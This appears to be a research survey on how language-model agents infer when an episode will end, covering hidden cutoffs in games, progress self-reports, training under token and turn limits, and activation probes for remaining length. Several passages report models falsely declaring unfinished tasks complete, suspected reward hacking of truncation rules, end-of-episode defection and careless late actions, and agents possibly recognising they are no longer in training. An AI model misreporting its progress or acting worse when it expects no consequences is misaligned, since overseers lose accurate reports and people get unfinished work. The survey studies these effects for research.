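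Each player thus controls part of the hazard. If the players attack independently with probabilities a and b, the hazard in any period before the tenth is

h = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

If both players attack with a probability of 10 percent, the hazard is 19 percent. A player who decides to attack raises the hazard to 100 percent, and one who decides not to lowers it to 10 percent.

Chupilkin ran 20 games with each of four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini). Of the 80 games, 51 ended with an attack in period 1, one ended with an attack in period 2, and 28 reached period 10 without an attack. The observed hazard was 64 percent in period 1, about 3 percent in period 2 and zero after that, up to the program's ten-period limit. All 20 of Sonnet's games lasted ten periods, while 19 of GPT-5's 20 ended in the first two. Episode lengths differed this much under the same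 program because the players behaved differently.

An attack ends such a game, so it always falls in the last period. A researcher who looked only at final steps would therefore find a perfect association between attacks and endings, even if no player had any information about the hidden limit. The relevant measure is the attack rate in each period among games still running. Nobody attacked in period 10 in any of the 28 surviving games, so these games show no sign that the players had inferred the limit.

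Three-player games with the same hidden limit are more suggestive. Of 80 games, 17 reached period 10, and two of those ended with an attack in that period. Sonnet's written reasoning described period 10 as a "natural focal point" for defecting at the end. Nothing in the prompt except the period number supported this, so the model probably guessed a round number that happened to be right.

When Chupilkin told two players that there would be exactly ten periods, all 80 games ended in an attack, 60 of them in period 1. Sonnet went from no attacks in 20 games to an attack in every game. The remaining length can matter a great deal when deciding whether to attack. Suppose attacking a peaceful opponent earns 3 points, a peaceful period earns 1, and the players earn nothing after the game ends. Attacking is then better than permanent peace only if the player expects fewer than two further periods.

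### How well language models report their progress

To use task progress as a cue, an agent has to know how much of the task it has done. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested this in τ²-bench, where an agent uses tools to solve a simulated customer's problems. They asked models to end every message to the customer with one of four labels: still gathering information, ready to act, something changed but the task unfinished, or completed. A program determined the correct label by replaying the conversation and checking the environment's state. Until the agent had changed something, the program accepted either of the first two labels.

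Eleven models attempted all 114 telecom tasks. Seven labeled their current stage of the task at least 93 percent of the time, and the other four almost never did. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose the right label 91 to 99 percent of the time before acting and 87 to 89 percent after completion, but only 6 to 12 percent during the work. Among the five models that did worst in the middle of a task, 82 to 90 percent of the wrong labels were for a stage the agent had already left. The other wrong labels marked the task as complete too early.

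Some newer models have the opposite weakness. GPT-6 Astra labeled every unfinished task correctly once it had started work, but recognized only 48 percent of completed ones. (Its score would have been zero if a formatting error had been counted.) Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, which attempted only part of the set, were also more accurate during the work than after it. When these three models mislabeled a completed task, they always chose an earlier stage.

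Wang and colleagues also built StageIF, a controlled test with 12 scripted scenarios in scheduling and customer support. Because the earlier turns are fixed text, each model faces the same history at the same stage. The scores are the percentages of cases in which the model gave the correct report when one was due:

| Model | Waiting for the user | Ready to act | One step done | Task finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
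| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 31.5 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 66.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.9 | 5.8 | 14.0 | 75.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 62.5 | 4.2 | 6.7 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.7 | 58.2 | 34.5 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 83.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 21.7 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.2 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 54.6 |

Most failures in StageIF were missing reports or tool calls in place of reports, and only a few were wrong labels. Putting the true stage in the prompt closed at most about a sixth of the gap between unfinished and finished tasks. A model that fails even when told the stage has a problem with reporting, so these scores probably understate how well the models could infer their progress. The wrong labels in τ²-bench are harder to explain this way.

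Changes in the environment can also lead models to report that an unfinished task is complete. When Wang and colleagues withdrew a tool that the model needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, false reports of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 percent across nine models. These reports were wrong about the task, but they may have been reasonable as predictions that the model's own part was over.

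The four labels are also too coarse to measure knowledge of the remaining steps. A task with one change made and one left gets the same label as a task with one change made and twenty left.

### Training agents to track progress

Asking a model to estimate its progress can make it worse at the task. Ma and colleagues had two models estimate their progress before each action in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The success rate fell from 57.4 to 53.5 percent for a DeepSeek model and from 42.8 to 36.3 percent for GPT-5.1. The rates rose to 59.6 and 47.3 percent, respectively, when the models first received example runs with progress estimates that a model had added afterward, with access to the outcome.

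Their training method, RePro, uses the same kind of hindsight. The agent estimates its progress during a run and again afterward, and earns a reward when the estimates agree. On WebShop, this raised average success by 6 to 12 percentage points for three small Qwen models, compared with training that only prompted for progress. The later estimates were 6 to 32 points higher in successful runs than in failed ones, while for the comparison agents the difference was less than 2 points. But the model already knew the outcome when it made the later estimates, so the difference is poor evidence that it could foresee success during the run.

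*PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to name its current stage at every step and keep only the observations it expects to need. The agent completed 81 percent of tasks across eight environments in an average of 9.5 steps, compared with 13 for earlier methods. With so little history, it can't count its steps from the text, but it still has a record of the stage it has reached. It was trained only on successful runs, so its training contained no examples of a cutoff interrupting unfinished work.

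### From progress to the end of the episode

A perfect progress estimate tells the agent F, the step at which it would finish, but the episode ends there only if finishing ends it and no cutoff comes first. Suppose that finishing does end the episode and that a cutoff has a 1 percent chance of ending it after each step. The finish then acts as a step cap under a constant hazard. The agent can expect about 99 more steps with 500 steps of work left, 92 with 250 left, 18 with 20 left, and 9.6 with 10 left. Progress becomes a useful cue once the remaining work is short compared with the time a cutoff usually takes.

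If finishing the task doesn't end the episode, progress by itself doesn't predict when the episode will end. A harness may give the agent another task, and a store that meets its sales target in June still has to operate until December.

An agent that decides when to stop can predict when an episode will end even if it misjudges its progress. In one telecom run from *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, the model declared the task done when the customer's connection had reached only 27.5 of the required 200 megabits per second, and the harness ended the episode.

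### Behavior near the end of a simulated year

Whether an agent should change its behavior as the end date approaches depends partly on how the final score treats unsold stock. The E-Commerce Bench score counts money, including unsettled payments, but not stock. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, that benchmark similarly counts only the money balance at the end of the year. *AutoVend* (2026), which simulates a network of vending machines for 180 days, also counts unexpired stock, valued at cost.

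Suppose an item costs ¥100 and would sell for ¥150. If unsold stock is valued at zero, buying the item is profitable on average only when the chance of selling it in time exceeds two thirds. If unsold stock is valued at cost, any chance of a sale is enough, ignoring storage costs. Agents should therefore run down their stock before the end when leftovers are worth nothing, but they have much less reason to when leftovers are valued at cost.

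The evidence that language models do this is weak. Fan and colleagues counted 46 orders canceled in the first 14 days of the year because the agent missed the two-day shipping deadline, and 115 in the last 14 days. Agents might have neglected orders because the year was almost over, but many stores were also much larger by then and had more orders to miss. Cancellations per order would be a better measure. Sixteen of the 18 models also negotiated worse prices in the second half of a run than in the first, but comparing six-month periods can't isolate any effect of the approaching end.

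In the most suggestive case, the possible cue is approaching bankruptcy rather than the date. In one run, Qwen3.5-Plus spent three fifths of its money on stock at the start of the year and sold too little of it. Its balance became negative on 2 May, and it liquidated three of its four stores one day before the ten-day limit expired. The timing is consistent with the agent expecting the run to end, but it might have done the same simply because it was short of cash.

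## What training teaches an agent about episode length

Training can give an agent information about an episode's length before the episode begins. Even if a designer removes the step counter, the token figures, the dates and every other cue, the agent's policy still depends on how long its training episodes lasted and, for a language model, on what its training text contained.

When many training episodes stop at the same limit, reward can shape an agent's policy to fit that limit, even if the agent couldn't state it. A language model can also learn limits stated in its training text, such as the size of a context window or the number of steps a benchmark allows.

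### How reward builds a limit into a policy

The Last Moment problem with ten steps shows how this happens. An untrained agent jumps at random, so over many episodes it jumps at every possible step. Most of these jumps lose points, but a jump at step 10 gains a point because its penalties would fall after the cutoff. Training makes an action more likely when its return is better than usual and less likely when its return is worse.

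What the agent learns depends on whether it can tell one step from another. If it can, a good result at step 10 changes its behavior only at that step, and after enough episodes it waits nine steps and then jumps. The reward is not defined in terms of a limit, but the agent learns where the limit is because jumping has no downside there.

If the agent can't tell the steps apart, it can learn only one value for jumping, the average over all the steps at which it jumped. If it jumped equally often at each step, that average is −3.5, so the agent learns never to jump.

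The same process can make an agent favor any action late in an episode if the action helps immediately and does harm later. Suppose a coding agent can save time with a careless edit that causes errors ten steps later. If training episodes always stop at step 200, the agent is never penalized for careless edits after step 190.

An agent can learn about episode length without an explicit clock. Pardo and colleagues note that some observations, such as the distance a robot has covered, correlate with time. They suggest this is one reason agents without a time input often perform fairly well.

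### What an agent that can't track time learns

In InvertedPendulum, a standard control task, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 1,000 steps. Pardo and colleagues compared how two agents learned to estimate their future return in this task. The agent given the remaining time quickly learned an accurate estimate that declined toward the end of the episode, while the other slowly learned a single average value for the whole episode.

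Suppose the pole never falls, each step earns 1 point and the discount factor is 0.99. The true value is about 100 at the start, 63 with 100 steps left and 10 with 10 steps left. An agent without time information would learn to estimate about 90 at every step. This estimate depends on the time limit, since a shorter limit would lower it, but the agent can't use it to tell when the end is near.

The three-step grid task shows how the limit enters such an average. In a cell that isn't next to a goal, the agent without time information learns the value

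v = 2/3 × (−1 + γv′) + 1/3 × (−1)

Here v′ is the value of the best neighboring cell, and every move subtracts 1 point. The agent has one, two or three steps left, so one third of its moves are its last, and the three-step limit acts as a one-in-three risk that the episode ends after any given move.

The apparent risk of a cutoff in a given state depends on which states the agent visits, so it changes during training. A beginner that drops the pole after 40 steps never reaches a limit of 1,000. As agents improve, they reach the limit more often, and an agent without time information then gets different returns from states that look the same. Pardo and colleagues suggest that this is why such agents often kept pace with time-aware ones at first and then stopped improving, as in a task with a simulated two-legged walker. The shift in apparent risk also undermines methods that reuse stored experience,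 since the stored cutoffs reflect where an earlier policy spent its time.

Partial-episode bootstrapping keeps the time limit out of the agent's value estimates. With this method, a Hopper agent trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

### Language-model answers that hit the limit

Reinforcement learning for language models usually caps the number of tokens in an answer or the number of turns in a run. An answer that hits the cap has no final result to check, so the developer has to decide how to score it.

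A common choice is to penalize it. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, does this by default but warns that the penalty can punish sound reasoning merely for being long. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), on a group of models for mathematics and programming, explains how a penalty teaches the limit. If a truncated answer scores 0 and a correct one scores 1, the expected score is

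P(the answer fits) × P(the answer is correct, given that it fits)

Training can raise the score by increasing either the share of answers that fit within the episode or the share of those that are correct. Suppose 60 percent of answers fit and 70 percent of those are correct, for a score of 42 percent. If the model answers faster, so that 90 percent fit, it scores 54 percent even if only 60 percent of those are correct.

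Something like this happened in the Skywork training, where the limit was 8,000 tokens and about 40 percent of answers were too long at first. Over the first 100 training updates, the score rose mainly because more answers fit within the limit. Accuracy among completed answers fell sharply during those updates and began to recover only afterward. In *PAEC* (2026), where the limit was 3,072 tokens, about a tenth of answers were too long at first, and the share fell as the model adapted.

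The alternative is masking, which means that truncated answers don't directly change the model. The Skywork method samples 16 answers to each problem and compares each score with the group's average, so the developer must also decide whether truncated answers count toward that average. Take a group with four correct answers, four wrong ones and eight truncated ones. The differences from the average, before the method rescales them, are:

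| Treatment of truncated answers | Correct | Wrong | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalize | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Mask, but count as 0 in the average | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Mask and leave out of the average | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

In the second row, the eight completed answers add up to +2, so training still favors finishing in time. In the third row, they add up to zero, so training gives the model no general incentive to finish. The experiments fit this pattern. When the researchers left truncated answers out entirely, accuracy among completed answers rose, but more answers were truncated and the overall score fell. The researchers suspected reward hacking, in which a model exploits the scoring rule. The version in the second row gave intermediate results. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, all three models were equally accurate, so the researchers kept the penalty, which also produced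 shorter answers.

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) reports that, with a limit of 20,000 tokens, masking truncated answers in training led to longer answers than penalizing them did. In some of its experiments, a growing share of the overlong answers repeated themselves endlessly. Penalizing endless repetition teaches a model to stop, which is useful under any limit, so some of what a model learns from truncation is not about the horizon.

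*DAPO* also proposes a graded penalty that increases with length once an answer passes a set point. A hard cutoff gives the same score to an answer that needed ten more tokens and one that needed ten thousand. With the graded penalty, an answer that is slightly too long loses less than one that is far too long, so the model gets more detailed feedback about where the limit lies.

### Limits that move during training

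Many developers start with a short limit, because training then takes less compute, and raise it later. In one Skywork experiment, the limit rose from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens after 540 updates. Answers immediately became longer and more accurate. About 500 updates later, the model was as accurate as one trained at 16,000 tokens from the start, and had taken about 100 fewer hours to train. Some of the initial growth in length may have come from answers that the old limit would have cut off. Still, further training can evidently undo a learned preference for short answers. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) applies the same idea to agents by raising the maximum number of turns in phases.

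Training can also adjust the turn limit to the agent's own run lengths. *Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) sets the maximum number of turns using the 90th percentile of the lengths of successful runs. If nine out of ten successful runs take 18 turns or fewer, the limit settles near 18. The limit therefore stays close to the length of the agent's longer successful runs. An agent could come to rely on this relationship, which may not hold in a later environment.

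A third approach varies the turn limit from task to task. BudgetMix, introduced in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), draws each task's limit at random from ten values between 10 and 100 percent of the full number of turns. The prompt gives the total and remaining turns, and a run that exceeds the limit without finishing gets no reward. Because the last step varies, a habit tied to one step doesn't help, and the agent has a reason to use the numbers in the prompt.

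### When the limit changes after training

Training a model under a length limit can shorten its answers even after the limit is raised. The Skywork researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter model on math competition problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens, before and after training it with a limit of 8,000. The average answer shrank from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, with similar accuracy.

However, an average length doesn't indicate what the limit was. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the models DAPO and Light-R1 settled at averages of around 5,000 tokens under a limit of 16,000 and about 9,000 under a limit of 24,000, respectively, during training. The models and training data differ, but similar averages can arise under different limits.

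In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), the last training stage had a limit of 32,000 tokens. Doubling the limit at test time improved all four reported scores, by 0.6 to 2.2 points for a model trained with masking and by 0.7 to 1.6 points for one trained with penalties. Both models could therefore still benefit from more tokens, even if they had partly adapted to their training limit.

Web agents offer a clearer case of a learned limit. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained agents on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, with limits of 5, 10 or 20 steps, and tested them with a limit of 30. Most tasks take about six steps. The agent trained with a limit of five often stopped too early in the tests, even though it had plenty of steps left.

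This training kept only the successful runs and made their actions more likely. With a limit of five steps, the agent learns only from solutions of at most five steps. This selection can teach an agent to finish early, even without a penalty for reaching the limit. The shorter limit also yielded fewer successful runs to learn from, which Shen and colleagues blame for part of the agent's poor performance.

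Zhu and colleagues tested the opposite change. They trained agents with the full number of turns, then tested them with less and stated the new budget in the prompt. The scores below are for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and give the percentage of tasks on which at least one of eight attempts succeeded:

| Task | Turns allowed in the test | Before training | Trained with full budget | Trained with BudgetMix |
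|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (crossing a grid) | 25% | 34.0 | 31.9 | 40.8 |
| | 100% | 58.5 | 78.0 | 79.6 |
| DeepCoder-MT (programming) | 25% | 42.8 | 31.5 | 45.5 |
| | 100% | 56.8 | 66.5 | 66.8 |
| BFCL (using tools) | 25% | 4.8 | 3.8 | 10.5 |
| | 100% | 37.8 | 45.0 | 47.2 |
| InterCode-SQL (database queries) | 25% | 29.8 | 27.0 | 33.1 |
| | 100% | 40.8 | 49.4 | 50.4 |

When limited to a quarter of the turns, the model trained with the full budget did worse on every task than the same model without training. This is probably because training with a generous limit affects how an agent behaves at the beginning of an episode as well as at the end. A run that succeeds after several corrected mistakes earns the same reward as one that succeeds directly, so training does little to discourage early mistakes.

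A comparison of single actions supports this explanation. Zhu and colleagues put the smaller Qwen3-4B in the same situations before and after training. The trained version chose the better action in only 42.8 percent of FrozenLake situations and 46.8 percent of programming situations. When the researchers deliberately inserted an error first, these figures were 65.7 and 67.3 percent.

The prompt gave these agents the new limit. They may have failed to use that information, or they may have used it but lacked the skill to work faster.

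### Limits learned from text

Researchers routinely publish the episode limits they use in experiments. In *Better, Faster, Stronger*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) allowed an agent 100 model calls per episode in ScienceWorld, which simulates elementary science experiments, and 30 in BabyAI, a grid world in which the agent follows written instructions. The limit in Crafter, a survival game, was 2,000 actions. A model that learned these figures from its training text and later recognized ScienceWorld would have reason to expect the episode to end at call 100, even in its first episode there.

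An agent can't be sure that a limit it learned in training still applies, because another researcher can choose a different one. Suppose half of all ScienceWorld experiments stop at 100 calls and half at 200. An agent that knows this and is still working at call 100 should put the chance of a cutoff there at one half. If it gets another call, it can rule out the lower limit and plan for 200.

A model might also learn how researchers tend to choose limits. Huang and colleagues chose limits of 100 and 30 calls because allowing more calls did little to improve success. A model familiar with this practice could estimate the limit of an unfamiliar benchmark from its difficulty.

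The published context window limits in a model's training data can be out of date for that model. Most of the text predates the model's release, so the limits it describes belong to older models unless the developer adds newer documentation.

Huang and colleagues published their limits but didn't test whether any model had learned them. A simple way to test this would be to take a model that has had no reinforcement learning in the environment and run it there under both the environment's real name and an invented one. If the model started to wrap up near call 100 only under the real name, it probably learned the limit from text.

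### A test that separates habit from inference

An agent that changes its behavior at the episode limit from training may be following a habit, or it may have inferred that the end is near. To tell these apart, a researcher could train an agent in episodes of 100 steps and then deploy it in episodes of 50 and 200. The task should include a repeatable action with an immediate benefit and a delayed penalty, so that the researcher can see whether the behavior returns later. The researcher would tell the agent the new limit in some episodes and give no information about it in others.

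For the 200-step episodes, the possible explanations predict different results:

| What drives the late behavior | New limit stated | No limit stated |
|---|---|---|
| A habit tied to the step count | Stays near step 100 | Stays near step 100 |
| Inference about when the episode will end | Moves to the end, near step 200 | Appears near step 100, because the old limit is the best guess |
| A cue that existed only in training, such as a final warning | Disappears | Disappears |

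Changing the limit without telling the agent isn't enough to distinguish reasoning from a fixed habit. An agent that reasons well but has no new information would behave like one following a habit, at least until step 100 has passed.

Another advantage of the 50-step episodes is that they contain only step counts the agent saw in training. Episodes longer than 100 steps include counts it never saw, so its behavior there might break down simply because they are unfamiliar. A Last Moment agent that trained with ten steps and now has five would never jump if it kept to its habit of jumping at step 10, and would score 0. If it used the stated limit, it would jump at step 5 and score 1.

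The result is hardest to interpret if the behavior disappears, because the agent might also have recognized that it was no longer in training. Comparing it with an agent trained on random episode lengths would help show how much behavior changes in long episodes for unrelated reasons.

No published experiment appears to include the full test. Shen and colleagues changed the limit but reported success rates and average run lengths, not how behavior changed at each step. Zhu and colleagues changed the limit and told the agents, but measured only success and the quality of individual actions. The Hopper agent that learned to dive just before step 300 would be a good subject for it, but Pardo and colleagues ran their million-step tests only on agents without a time input, which had not learned to dive.

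## Reading remaining length from a model's activations

An agent's behavior is only indirect evidence of what it has inferred about when an episode will end. Researchers with access to the agent's language model can also look for an estimate of the remaining length in its activations, the several thousand numbers that represent each token at each layer. If these numbers vary with the remaining length in a regular way, a simple formula can recover the length from them.

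### What a linear probe can show

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

r̂ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations, b is a constant and r̂ is the predicted number of remaining tokens. To train the probe, a researcher runs the model on many texts, records the activations and the true remaining length at each token, and finds the probe weights that minimize the average squared error. This training does not change the model. The researcher then tests the probe on new texts. For example, if a probe used only two activations, with weights of 10 and −5 and a constant of 20, then activations of 3 and 2 would give a prediction of 10 × 3 − 5 × 2 + 20 = 40 tokens.

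The probe is a weighted sum of the model's activations because a large network might predict the remaining length through a calculation that the model never performs. A weighted sum can do very little calculation, so if it predicts the length, the model already represents the length, or something that correlates with it, in an accessible form.

A probe's small error means little unless it beats a baseline that uses the typical lengths but not the activations. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a target that is always zero, which a probe predicts perfectly although the activations contain no information about it. Similarly, if every answer had 50 tokens, a probe could predict the total length from any activations.

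Even an accurate probe for remaining steps doesn't show that the model uses that information. Suppose every episode has 100 steps and an agent's activations encode the number of elapsed steps, perhaps because the agent numbers its log entries. A researcher can turn a probe for elapsed steps into one for remaining steps by reversing the sign of every weight and adjusting the constant, since the number of remaining steps is 100 minus the number elapsed. The new probe is just as accurate even if the agent has no information about the limit, because the number 100 comes from the researcher's labels.

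To find out whether a model uses what a probe reads, researchers have to intervene. The weights define a direction, w, in the space of activations. Steering adds some of that direction while the model runs, with a strength α:

h′ = h + α w/‖w‖

Ablation removes whatever the activations already contain along the direction:

h′ = h − (w·h/‖w‖²) w

If steering along a direction changes the model's behavior, the direction can influence that behavior. The model probably relied on the direction in normal operation if ablating it removes one behavior and leaves others intact.

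### Predicting the length of an answer

Merzouk and colleagues applied this method to the length of single answers. They used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B) and seven datasets. In two synthetic datasets, the prompt is an instruction to count up to or down from a number between 0 and 300. The other five contain school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro), problems that require long reasoning (OpenThoughts) and trivia questions (TriviaQA). They didn't run Mistral on the trivia questions, which left 20 combinations of model and dataset.

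One probe uses the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict the length of the whole answer before the model starts writing. The other, called the running probe here, uses the activations at each token of the answer to predict how many tokens remain.

Merzouk and colleagues compared the running probe with two baselines. The constant baseline always predicts the median remaining length in the test data. The countdown baseline starts from the prompt probe's estimate and subtracts one for each token. If the prompt probe predicts 200 tokens, the countdown predicts about 150 after 50 tokens, whatever the model has written by then.

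In an illustration with a four-token answer, the true remaining counts are 4, 3, 2 and 1. The countdown predicts 9, 8, 7 and 6, five too many each time. The running probe, whose estimate can rise as well as fall, predicts 6, 3, 4 and 1, for an average error of one token.

The prompt probe beat the constant baseline in all 20 combinations. On the five natural-language datasets, its average error was between 0.57 and 0.88 times the baseline's. For Llama on GSM8K, the probe's error was 42 tokens and the baseline's was 59.

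Some of that error is unavoidable because the models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce answers of different lengths. When Merzouk and colleagues drew ten answers from Llama for each GSM8K problem, an answer differed from the median of the other nine by 35 tokens on average. If 35 tokens is the lowest achievable error, the probe achieved 69 percent of the possible improvement over the constant baseline. A simple regression on the prompt's length and vocabulary achieved about half the probe's improvement, so part of what the probe detects may be the type of question.

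Once the model starts writing, the running probe can revise the estimate. The table gives the average errors for Llama, in tokens:

| Dataset | Constant | Countdown | Running probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting up | 117.8 | 29.8 | 34.4 |
| Counting down | 117.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| GSM8K | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| MATH | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| OpenThoughts | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 |
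| TriviaQA | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |

Across the three models, the running probe beat the constant baseline in all 20 combinations. It beat the countdown by more than one token in 13, including all six for Mistral. It was within a token of the countdown in two, and worse by more than a token in the other five.

Fitting a large number of weights does not by itself explain the results. On GSM8K, probes that Merzouk and colleagues trained on shuffled lengths had errors of about 67 tokens, compared with 34.5 for a probe trained on the true lengths in the same run. The signal also appears in a larger model, Qwen3-32B, where the running probe's error was 0.38 times that of the constant baseline, although this figure comes from a single training run.

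The comparison with the countdown is less conclusive than it looks, because the countdown makes poor use of the number of tokens already written. Suppose half of all answers to a certain kind of question have 100 tokens and half have 300, and the prompt probe predicts 200. After 150 tokens, the countdown predicts 50 more. But an answer that has passed 100 tokens must have 300, so 150 remain. A predictor given only the token count and the two possible lengths would get this right.

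The running probe can learn the same correction, because a transformer's activations contain information about position. Some of its advantage may come from the number of tokens already generated rather than from any representation of the work ahead. We could estimate how much by comparing the probe with a baseline that predicts the median remaining length among answers that have lasted equally long, but the study doesn't include one.

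### Transfer to other kinds of text

If a model has a general representation of remaining length, a probe trained on one kind of text should work on others. Merzouk and colleagues tested this by training the running probe on one dataset and testing it on another against that dataset's constant baseline. Probes trained on natural-language data beat the baseline in 29 of 44 cases, but probes trained on counting tasks did so in only 2 of 28, both when trained on counting up and tested on counting down.

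In a counting task, the answer's length depends on a single number in the prompt. A probe can predict the remaining length by tracking that number, but this doesn't help it with a trivia question. A probe trained on Llama's counting-up answers had an average error of 229 tokens on MMLU-Pro, compared with 172 for the constant baseline.

Training a probe on natural language didn't guarantee that it would beat the baseline either. For Llama, the probe trained on OpenThoughts beat the baseline on MMLU-Pro and both counting tasks, but its error on GSM8K was 108 tokens, compared with 70 for the baseline. So the probes detect something more general than patterns specific to one dataset, but they don't reliably predict remaining length on every kind of text.

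### "Wait" and steering

A model that finds a mistake in its reasoning often writes "Wait" and tries again, which makes the answer longer. If its activations represent the remaining length, the estimate read from them should rise at that point. Merzouk and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, because Llama never wrote "Wait" in its 1,313 answers. Qwen wrote it 55 times in 1,287 answers.

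On average, the running probe's estimate rose by 72.8 tokens at "Wait" and fell by 0.7 at comparison tokens in other answers. The researchers chose 100 comparison tokens for each "Wait" and matched them for position and for the size of the probe's errors in that answer. The estimate rose at 95 percent of the "Wait" tokens and 48 percent of the comparison tokens.

The model may have represented the extra work to come, but a simpler explanation is that the probe responded to the word "Wait" itself. The activations at a token also encode that token, and "Wait" usually appears well before the end of an answer. A probe that had learned to add 70 tokens whenever the word appeared would therefore show the same jump. Comparing occurrences of "Wait" that precede short and long continuations could separate the two explanations.

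All 55 cases came from the half of the answers in which the probe made its largest errors. In one answer the researchers picked as an illustration, the probe's estimate jumped from 71 to 277 tokens when about 800 remained.

Steering tests whether the probe's direction can affect the length of the model's answers. Merzouk and colleagues added this direction to Llama's activations at layer 24 while the model answered the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. As they varied the strength from −8 to +8, answers went from 0.65 to 1.21 times their normal length. The average was 155 tokens at −8 and 283 at +8, compared with 227 without steering.

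The other two layers gave less orderly results. At layer 8, a strength of +4 made answers shorter instead of longer. At layer 16, the same strength made 67 percent of answers reach the 1,024-token limit. The researchers chose layer 24 and the range of strengths after seeing the results for all three layers.

The experiment shows that steering along this direction can change the length of an answer in one model on one dataset. It doesn't show that the model normally uses an estimate of the remaining length, because steering might just make the token that ends the answer more or less likely. Merzouk and colleagues didn't compare the direction with random directions of the same size, so the effect may not be specific to it. They also didn't measure whether the steered answers were correct. Ablating the direction during normal writing would test more directly whether the model uses it, but they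 didn't do this.

### Why a hidden cutoff is a different target

These probes measure how close the model is to ending its answer on its own, not how close it is to an imposed cutoff. Merzouk and colleagues excluded answers that reached the 1,024-token limit. For Llama, these were less than 1 percent of answers on GSM8K, about 15 percent on MATH and about a third on OpenThoughts.

Putting these answers back would not be enough to test for leakage, because the limit was always 1,024 tokens. At token t, the distance to the cutoff was 1,024 − t, so a probe that tracked position could predict it exactly, even though the prompts did not mention the limit.

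The exclusion can also make a probe seem to detect more than it does. An answer in the sample that has reached token 1,000 can have at most 24 tokens left, because the researchers removed all longer answers. A probe can learn this pattern from position alone. As Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge, their results don't address whether a model can predict that an answer will overrun the limit.

### Other probes of length and progress

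According to Merzouk and colleagues, Piotrowski and co-authors had already predicted remaining length from activations in 2025, for three models of similar size, using 1,000 general instructions. Their predictors were neural networks, which makes it harder to tell how much of the calculation took place in the model and how much in the predictor. They also trained and tested on a single collection of prompts, so their results don't show whether the predictors transfer to other collections.

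*LARFT* (Zhang, Du et al., 2026) trains models to write a requested number of words by rewarding answers close to that length and teaching the models to count the words in their own finished text. To test whether the models represent length internally, the researchers gave 100 prompts asking for 128 to 512 words to three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, then trained probes to predict the actual length of the answers.

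At the first token of the answer, the probes' predictions had almost no correlation with the final length in the early layers, but the correlation rose sharply around layer 10 of 28. It was highest in the LARFT-trained version. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as planning. However, the prompts stated the desired length, so a probe could do well by decoding the requested length from the activations. A model that follows length instructions more closely would then show a higher correlation even if its planning were no better, because its answers would be closer to the requested length.

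At the last token, the probes worked from layer 2 onward. The answer is complete at that token, so the probes measure elapsed length, which position information can supply.

In the same paper, training models only to count the words in finished text barely changed how well they met length targets. On a 100-point scale, Llama-3.2-3B went from 40.9 to 40.7 and Qwen2.5-3B from 46.0 to 46.8. But when the researchers then rewarded models for meeting the targets, those that had practiced counting scored 3.93 points higher on average than those that hadn't. The models had apparently learned something useful from counting but didn't use it to meet the targets until they were rewarded for doing so.

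A probe can also predict progress, the fraction of a text that is complete. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) divides written reasoning into ten equal parts and trains linear probes to identify which part a token belongs to. The activations contain this information, but the signal is weaker in longer reasoning.

If a model has both the elapsed tokens, t, and the progress, p, the remaining length follows:

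remaining tokens = t(1 − p)/p

After 3,000 tokens at 75 percent progress, 1,000 tokens remain. If the model can only place its progress between 70 and 80 percent, the remaining length could be anywhere from 750 to about 1,290 tokens. Early estimates are much less useful. If the model can tell only that its progress is at most 10 percent after 300 tokens, at least 2,700 tokens remain, with no upper bound.

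Position may also be a confounder here. If most reasoning runs to about 2,000 tokens, token 1,000 is usually near the middle, so a probe that tracked only position would do well on typical examples. It would do worse on unusually long ones. That would be consistent with the weaker signal, but long reasoning could also be harder to predict for other reasons.

An outside program can act on such a prediction even if the model does not. *Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a system by Liu and Wang that saves computation by using a small recurrent network to follow a model's activations and estimate the best point to stop its reasoning. The system shows that a separate network can extract a useful stopping signal, but not that the model was using one.

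Attempts to probe for text further ahead have been less successful. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained a model with about 300 million parameters on sentences from an artificial grammar, and used all the activations from the start of a sentence to predict the symbols the model would write later. The predictions were clearly better than chance only for the very next symbol. When they predicted the model's later activations instead, the error was similar at every distance. The researchers consider the results inconclusive, even though their probes were small neural networks, which can detect more than linear probes.

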